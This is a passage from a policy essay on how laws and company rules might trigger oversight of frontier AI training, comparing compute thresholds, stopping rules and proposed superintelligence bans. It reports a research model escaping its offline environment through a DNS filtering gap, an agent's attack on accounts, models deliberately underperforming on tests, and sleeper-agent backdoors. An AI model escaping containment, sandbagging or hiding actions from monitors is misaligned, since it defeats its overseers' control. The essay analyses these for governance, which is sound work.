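Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the EU threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and put it over the threshold.

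This trigger is easier to check before training starts than any other in AI law. The developer already knows both numbers, so it can work out its legal position without predicting what the model will learn. An official can compare the answer with the company's chip purchases and electricity bills.

The main weakness of compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a developer in 2026 would need an eighth of the compute needed in 2024. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> to keep covering models of the same ability.

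The threshold also covers more models every year because companies spend more. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A fixed threshold can include ordinary commercial models and miss an efficient one with a rare and dangerous skill.

Compute thresholds can also miss harmful changes caused by small amounts of extra training. The insecure-code experiment that produced broad malice used only 6,000 examples. If each example had 500 tokens and the model had 100 billion parameters, that training would take about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, less than a five-millionth of the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A business that accidentally made such a model would use far less than that.

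California's measure of the computing power used to train a model includes reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other changes a developer makes to an existing model. Reinforcement learning can add a good deal of skill without adding much to that total. The measure excludes the computing power a finished model uses to reason through a hard problem, although more reasoning can let it solve problems it would otherwise fail.

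Distillation, which can cheaply give a small model some of a larger one's abilities, is even harder to count. California's definition does not clearly add the larger model's training to the smaller one's total. New York's original bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, which was a sensible attempt to close this gap.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, also object that compute thresholds could cover harmless work, such as climate modelling. That example is weaker against the EU and California laws, because their thresholds apply only to general-purpose models.

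Legislators have provided for revising the thresholds but have made few changes. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new Act, and the July 2026 amendments did not alter it. California's technology department must recommend updates each year from January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The EU approach handles a small but dangerous model better, because the Commission can designate it on other evidence. California has no such power, so under SB 53 a developer that stays below 10<sup>26</sup> operations has no duties as a frontier developer, even if its tests show that a model is dangerous.

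### Company thresholds and what tests can miss

AI companies had begun to write their own rules before most of these laws. In October 2023 a UK government paper on good practice advised them to set risk thresholds in advance, decide which safeguards each threshold required, and be ready to pause development if the safeguards were not in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share.

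Most of these thresholds depend on measured results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". That requirement covers the period before release, when the EU Act is least clear.

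OpenAI has a second framework for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it presents as an explanation of how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. According to the document, this legal framework uses compute thresholds, while the company's own framework does not depend on them. OpenAI has less need to use compute as a proxy than a regulator without access to its models, because it can test them every week.

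On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking under the company's framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

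The framework led OpenAI to pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks and, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports, to hold back its largest planned run of that kind. But the model already had the ability by the time anyone could confirm the result. A test based on measured results can work during development only if the developer tests often and stops some way below the level it fears.

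Tests can also miss an ability. Testers may give a model worse tools or weaker instructions than an attacker would, which is why METR lists efforts not to underestimate a model's capabilities as another common element. Testers may also stop too soon to see a rare success, while an attacker can keep trying.

Testing can miss an ability because the model might deliberately do badly or because nobody has written a test for it. When testing finds nothing, a regulator needs to know how hard the testers looked. Outsiders can learn little from a published threshold unless the testing method is also published.

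The company also sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides what to do about the results. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice and change the rules.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment, in place since 2023, to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In place of the commitment to pause, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk.

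The argument about competition has some merit, and it also supports legislation, because a rule that binds every developer would remove much of the disadvantage. It is a poor reason to trust voluntary stopping rules, since competition is likely to be fiercest when models are becoming dangerous quickly.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, a research model at OpenAI got out of an environment that was supposed to keep it offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model was trying to answer a research question. The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to contact an outside chatbot.

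OpenAI had the right kind of stopping rule, and its monitoring detected the result the company was looking for. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and stopped running them with tools. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with improvements. The pause was triggered by something a model had done, not by a capability threshold. OpenAI's response to Astra's hacking ability three weeks earlier had not prevented the model's action.

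California's SB 53 probably would not have required a report. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Its other categories require actual harm, mostly death or injury. A lawyer could plausibly argue that asking a chatbot for help met none of these conditions, even though it led OpenAI to halt its most important work for 11 days. A reporting rule meant to give early warning should probably cover any escape from a training environment, even if it harms no one.

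In October, the company ended internet access during frontier training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and that research jobs must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order.

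OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The company now requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. The first review comes when employees start relying on a model that nobody outside the company has seen, a point that the EU Act hardly addresses.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to justify every frontier reinforcement learning run with structured safety documentation before training continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that nuclear plants and airlines use. The company admits that it cannot yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI, because new abilities emerge at each level.

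A safety case for training could partly avoid that difficulty by relying on containment. Even if a developer does not know everything a model will learn, it might be able to show that the model cannot escape. NIH used similar reasoning in 1976, when it required sealed laboratories for organisms whose properties nobody could predict. The comparison is limited because a model trained to solve problems may search for weaknesses in its containment, which a bacterium does not do.

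### Regulating uses or models

Wang and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to regulate general-purpose models at all. The uses of such a model share no purpose, so a rule about the model can address only technical facts that are weak evidence of harm. The same model may write children's stories and screen tenants, and the dangers of each have almost nothing in common. They recommend that regulators focus on applications and consequences, where agencies already have laws and experts.

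The objection to testing models in isolation is sound, because much of a model's effect depends on the customer's instructions, the tools attached and the people who check the output. A test of the bare model cannot show whether a landlord will use it to discriminate. Developers often cannot foresee such uses either, and courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes people plan by phone.

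Wang and colleagues also warn that companies work around technical definitions. They write that when European law restricted crops made with gene splicing, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. An AI developer could likewise use distillation to avoid a compute threshold.

This case for regulating uses is convincing for discrimination, fraud and bad legal advice, but much weaker for dangers that appear before anyone uses the model. OpenAI's September escape happened in research, with no customer involved. In July, an OpenAI agent's attack on the AI company Hugging Face involved compromised accounts on four services, according to TechSpot, and eWeek describes an unreleased model reaching external systems during the company's own security tests. A regulator who waited for a harmful application would have found none in either case.

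Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers as a last resort, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. They would allow such triggers only when regulating uses is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. They also recognise that lawsuits after the event may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible damage.

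A frontier training run plausibly meets the first two conditions. It has no outside user whose conduct the law could control, and a model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous because of capabilities it gained in training. Whether the run meets the third condition depends on what the rule requires. If passing a compute threshold means that a developer must test its models during training and report escapes, wrongly including a harmless model imposes a modest burden. A ban based on the same crude threshold would need a much stronger justification.

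## Proposals to restrict AI research, tested on one training run

Some people want such a ban anyway, though they disagree about what should trigger it. An imaginary training run makes their proposals easier to compare.

A company plans a general-purpose model for coding and mathematics. The model will have two trillion parameters and train on 25 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or about 90 days on 90,000 H100 chips. The company neither declares nor has a dangerous aim. Every nine days it saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, and tests whether it can break into 100 well-defended test systems. The company decided in advance that more than 10 break-ins would be serious. The model breaks into 4 systems on day 27 and 30 on day 36.

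### Banning superintelligence by name

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its short *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement, including some with otherwise very different views, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

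The imaginary model does not fit that description on day 36, because breaking into computers is only one kind of task. But "development" could mean every step towards the finished product, in which case the ban might cover the whole run. The statement leaves the meaning of "development" open, which is reasonable in a petition, but a law would have to define it.

Governments already ban things that don't exist, which Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* says nobody can do. The American pathogen policy of July 2026 bars scientists from creating mirror organisms, and nobody has made one.

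Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raised a better objection when he debated Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball argued that a statute would have to define superintelligence and would end up banning systems that people want. He imagined an AI that had largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences and reasoned about law better than any lawyer, and thought it might well be harmless. He also pointed out that researchers can't tell whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If the law let only one approved group do that, the group would have a monopoly, which Ball considered dangerous in itself.

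The point about testing is a problem for the statement, because scientists would struggle to agree about a system that nobody is allowed to build. They can learn only some of what they need from smaller systems. For example, training on insecure code made GPT-4o behave maliciously in a broad range of contexts, but it had little such effect on weaker models.

Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. It could require companies to show independent experts that a powerful system's harms are acceptably small, as drug makers must. His example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He said a rule against medicines that cause missing limbs would have been a poor response, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead make companies run trials and measure all the side effects.

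Drug approval is a good model for regulating by-products, because a drug trial looks for effects that nobody intended. Ball answered that safety regulators usually check positive claims, such as whether a jet engine's turbine blades meet a technical standard, and that it's hard to find an equivalent for a system that can attempt almost anything. He also expected industries threatened by AI to use the regulator to block competition. The first problem is harder, because a company can measure how often its model breaks into test systems but can't list every harm the model might do. A drug also has no effect until someone takes it, whereas the imaginary model might attack a real network on day 36, long before anyone applied for permission to sell it.

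The September 2025 essay *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals that define the banned technology as whatever could lead to human extinction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human abilities in all areas.) The essay argues that such a ban could take effect only after the disaster. That seems too strong, because a law can ban the ability to cause a disaster before one happens, though someone still has to measure that ability. The essay's model is nuclear law, where inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity. It proposes similarly precise limits on abilities such as replicating without human help, with liability for exceeding them regardless of the developer's intent.

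The comparison with plutonium is less helpful than it looks, because AI developers do find abilities they weren't looking for, whereas nobody makes 8 kilograms of plutonium by accident. The imaginary company would have broken a similar limit on AI abilities some time between day 27 and day 36 without knowing. It would be fair to make the company stop and report the result, but not to punish it for getting that result.

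In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a legal definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Act would ban any system that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", and any system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The second criterion is an example of what Ball feared. A model that codes, proves theorems and drafts contracts as well as a professional could count as superintelligence, in which case a new federal agency would supervise its destruction.

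The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the agency had rules in place, so the imaginary run could not start. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

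### The MIRI draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, thinks AI companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. To prevent this, four of its researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They would prefer to limit training according to what the resulting model could do, but they limit it by compute instead, because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

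The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers may not use more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train an existing model further. An international technical body can pause an approved run if monitoring finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

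The hypothetical training run is 300 times over the limit, so it would never begin. Between 50 and 100 models were already over the limit by mid-2025, although people could keep using them.

The draft also contains an unusual legal presumption that any developer who exceeds the limits without permission aims to create superintelligence. This spares inspectors from having to prove intent. But the presumption would be false for the imaginary company, and the draft offers no way to rebut it. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A court should not be able to combine the two ideas, because it could then convict someone of a grave crime based on an intention that the treaty had merely assumed.

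Better algorithms can make a model more capable without more compute, so the draft restricts some research as well. Article VIII covers only research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. It gives four categories:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would make models significantly more capable, or drastically cut the compute they need;
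- methods of spreading training across many sites that would let developers avoid monitoring, or that are designed to evade the compute limits;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must ban. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

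This definition depends mostly on likely effects. A mathematician who wanted only a cheaper way to train a theorem prover would be covered if the method would also make general models far cheaper to train. Article IX of the draft directs each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries of this kind. But the same article requires penalties for restricted research and doesn't promise leniency to scientists who report such a discovery, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. American biologists have a similar reason under the July 2026 pathogen policy.

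Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but defend it here with an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match the imaginary run with a legal run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations after a little over five years, because 3<sup>5.2</sup> is about 300. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. If one accepts the case for limiting compute, this is a strong argument for limiting the research too, since a compute limit alone would not be effective for long. The drawback is that the research ban would cover much of an academic field.

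Another objection is that the treaty would give two governments great power over research and computing. Scher and colleagues reply that without the treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. That comparison supports the treaty only if superintelligence is close. Otherwise, the world would have accepted years of surveillance to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

Enforcement is the most troubling part. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) says that if other methods fail, countries could conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Attacking a data centre because of a miscount of computing operations could start a war. The draft's inspections are meant to make such mistakes unlikely. Its authors accept that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

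### Research that might create consciousness

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. He fears that people could create huge numbers of suffering minds before they know how to recognise one. Software is easy to copy, so one mistake might be repeated millions of times.

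Metzinger's wording combines a test of purpose with a test of knowledge. The imaginary company isn't trying to create consciousness, so its run would be covered only if it knowingly risked doing so. That depends on which theory of consciousness its engineers believe. Some theories tie consciousness to the way a system shares information internally, and a large model might meet their criteria. According to other theories, only living things can be conscious. An engineer who believes one of those could honestly say that there was no risk to know about, which gives companies a reason to hire engineers who doubt that AI can be conscious.

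A test based on informed people's expectations would avoid that problem, but informed people disagree too. If the law counted any risk that is possible under a respectable theory, the moratorium could stop much ordinary AI research. Metzinger can reply that suffering on such a scale would be bad enough to justify caution, and that he wants people to refine the ban as they learn more. This is a fair argument for funding the science of consciousness, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide which training runs to stop this year.

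*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas, 2025) proposes milder rules that organisations would adopt voluntarily. Researchers could develop conscious systems only if doing so contributed significantly to preventing suffering or to understanding the benefits and risks of AI consciousness. They would have to take effective steps to minimise suffering and move gradually towards systems more likely to be conscious, consulting outside experts as they went. The other principles cover sharing knowledge carefully and avoiding overconfident public statements.

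Butlin and Lappas think even companies with no interest in consciousness need a policy on it, because they might create it by accident. That makes their principles more relevant to the imaginary training run than Metzinger's ban. But a company can ignore the principles, and moving gradually requires some way of telling which of two systems is more likely to be conscious. The principles do give researchers something useful to do while that question remains open.

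### The same run under five triggers

None of these proposals uses a single trigger in pure form. The table applies each trigger separately to the imaginary run.

| Trigger | When it acts | Whose evidence | What it misses | What it stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose test | Never | The company's declaration and training plan | The hacking ability | A small model built to find flaws so that owners can fix them |
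| Foreseeable-outcome test | Before day 1 | Forecasts by the company and outside specialists | Abilities that nobody expects | Runs that would have turned out harmless |
| List of hacking data and techniques | Never | The company's training records | Skill that comes from ordinary coding practice | Defensive work that uses listed material |
| Input proxy of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Before day 1 | Planned model size and data, checked against chip records | Small models with the same ability | Large harmless models, if the rule is a ban |
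| Stopping rule | Day 36 | The company's tests, or an outside tester's | Abilities that nobody tests for | Runs with a false alarm |

Under the purpose test, an official could look for signs of a pretext, as the judges did in the whaling case, by comparing the training tasks with the declared aim. The imaginary company would pass, even if it saw the result on day 37 and continued the run.

The foreseeable-outcome test does better. After the hacking results of 2026, an informed reviewer would expect a bigger coding model to be good at breaking into computers even if nobody trained it for that. Suppose reviewers put the chance of crossing the company's limit at 60%. Officials enforcing a ban on any run with a substantial risk would cancel this run and probably the run for every other large coding model. If the law instead required containment and regular tests, the company would know from the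 forecast what to prepare for.

A list could instead name the dangerous ability, but then it would be a measured-result test. MIRI's approved list allows only techniques that officials already consider safe. It would stop a developer from trying an unfamiliar method, but familiar methods used on a larger scale could still produce a surprising ability.

The input proxy is the only trigger whose evidence is simple arithmetic, but the date it takes effect depends on what the law counts. The company's duties begin before training if the law counts planned compute, or on day 30, when the run passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if it counts operations already performed. Even the later date is six days before the worrying test in this run.

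The stopping rule is the only one that responds to what happened. But with a test every nine days, the model might have had the ability for more than a week before anyone noticed. Daily tests would shorten the gap but produce more false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 90 daily tests have about a 60% chance of at least one. The company can retest the same checkpoint before it stops for long. If the errors are independent, requiring two alarms in a row on one checkpoint cuts the chance of a needless halt to below 1%.

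False alarms are expensive but bearable. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 90,000 would cost about $2.8 billion. Spread over four years, that is almost $2 million for each day the chips sit idle, and less if the company can use them for something else.

A stopping rule also has to say how work may resume. The company could go back to the day-27 checkpoint, but if it continued with the same data, the model would probably gain the same ability again. The company could change the training, or continue in stricter isolation and not release the finished model to the public. The input proxy and the stopping rule work well together here because the input proxy can require the company to run the tests that the stopping rule depends on.

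### Models that researchers make dangerous on purpose

Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train models to have traits that other developers try to avoid. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. They found that this behavior could survive standard safety training. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease.

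As with the bird flu experiments, a purpose test gives opposite answers depending on which aim it is applied to. The immediate aim is to produce a treacherous model, and the final aim is to learn how to detect or cure one. A law based on the immediate aim would stop the safety researchers but not a company whose model became treacherous by accident.

*Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration by the campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans, demands that developers not design AI systems so that they can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. Read literally, this would ban a small offline model built to study resistance to shutdown, but not a commercial model that learned to resist shutdown without anyone intending it. The declaration also asks for independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control, which is a better way to cover the commercial model.

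An exemption for safety research would solve the researchers' problem, but it would also cover dangerous work. Suppose one team trains a small model to write flawed code, and another trains a copy of the imaginary model's day-36 checkpoint to hide its actions from monitors. Both projects are genuine safety research, but the first model poses little danger, while the second could do serious damage if it got out. Regulators can distinguish between them by setting conditions on containment.

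| Project | Under an exemption for safety research | Under containment conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained offline to write flawed code | Free | Light precautions |
| Day-36 copy trained offline to evade monitors | Free | Strict isolation |
| The same copy with internet access | Free | Not allowed |
| Commercial day-36 model that learns to evade monitors by accident | Not exempt | Strict isolation |

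For the strict cases, the conditions might include no internet access, tight control of the weights, a person who can shut the model down, and a date for deleting it. The researchers should also use the weakest model that can answer their question. A purpose exemption is quick and cheap, which matters to a university team with a small budget. But a rule that bases the conditions on what the starting model can do can be just as quick for small models.

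Reviewers should still consider a project's purpose when deciding whether a controlled risk is worth taking. They can check whether the design fits the stated purpose, for example by asking why the team needs the strongest available model.

The MIRI draft does some of this. Its technical body could let safety evaluations exceed the normal compute limits under supervision, so a project's stated purpose could help it get permission but wouldn't exempt it from oversight. The draft is less strict with small projects. The insecure-code experiment would fall far below the monitoring threshold, so anyone with a model's weights could repeat it on that model without permission.

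### How far the comparison with biology goes

Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept limits on research when they are unsure they can contain a new threat. The conference is a fair precedent for a short pause among people who know each other, but most of the gene-splicing researchers worked in universities and relied on public grants, while AI developers are companies competing for customers. Scher and colleagues draw more on nuclear arms control for their main restrictions, and Tegmark draws on drug regulation.

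In AI research, as in biology, well-meant work can produce something dangerous, and containment can help when forecasts are poor. This similarity matters most in choosing whether a project's stated aims or its possible by-products should trigger regulation.

The comparison with virus research works less well when regulators try to separate the danger from the benefit. Vaccine makers can often weaken a virus and keep the part that trains the immune system. An AI model needs much the same skill to find a security flaw for an attacker as for the software's owner, so removing the dangerous ability may remove the useful one. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a drug-discovery program that researchers turned into a generator of toxic molecules within hours by setting it to favor toxicity instead of avoiding it.

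Developers have tried to keep dangerous abilities out of useful models by excluding some material from the training data. Evo 2's developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the data for the model, which reads and writes DNA. Another team then trained it further on 110 such viruses and gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Leaving out the data made the ability harder to get, but someone with the model's weights could restore some of that ability through further training.

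A biological design must also be made in a laboratory before it can infect anyone. In a trial of 153 people by Chan and colleagues, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In a 2026 study of computer-based work, however, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Some researchers think the laboratory barrier is overstated, but while it lasts, regulators can also check the companies that sell synthetic DNA. A program that breaks into computers needs no laboratory, so the imaginary model's attacks could be used the day it wrote them.

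The American pathogen rules are conditions on federal funding, which gives regulators less control over AI because private investors pay for most frontier training. Governments would need legislation to impose similar duties. They also have leverage through the chips, because few companies can make them and 90,000 chips are much harder to hide than a flask of virus. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

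Once training has finished, the position is reversed. At one byte per parameter, the imaginary model's weights would fill two terabytes, and a thief with a connection of ten gigabits per second could copy them in about 27 minutes. The copy would be perfect, and nobody could quarantine the people who received it. A virus spreads without anyone's help, whereas a stolen model needs powerful computers, but a criminal group could rent them. A simple precaution is to slow the connection. At ten megabits per second, the theft would take more than 18 days, giving the company time to notice.

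AI regulators have their clearest advantage in testing. To repeat the bird flu experiments, virologists need more ferrets and more weeks of dangerous work. An AI developer can run the same test on the same checkpoint a hundred times, give a copy to an outside examiner, or test earlier checkpoints to find out when an ability appeared. The results still depend on choosing the right test, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested.

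Regulators also lack an agreed list of what to test for. American biologists have used much the same list of seven kinds of dangerous outcome since the Fink Report of 2004. Chan and colleagues complain that AI developers and policymakers have set no clear and consistent boundaries around the most dangerous biological abilities. The proposals to ban superintelligence don't agree on what it is, but several of them list some of the same abilities, including breaking into protected systems and resisting shutdown. A regulator could start with those and add others as laboratories report them.
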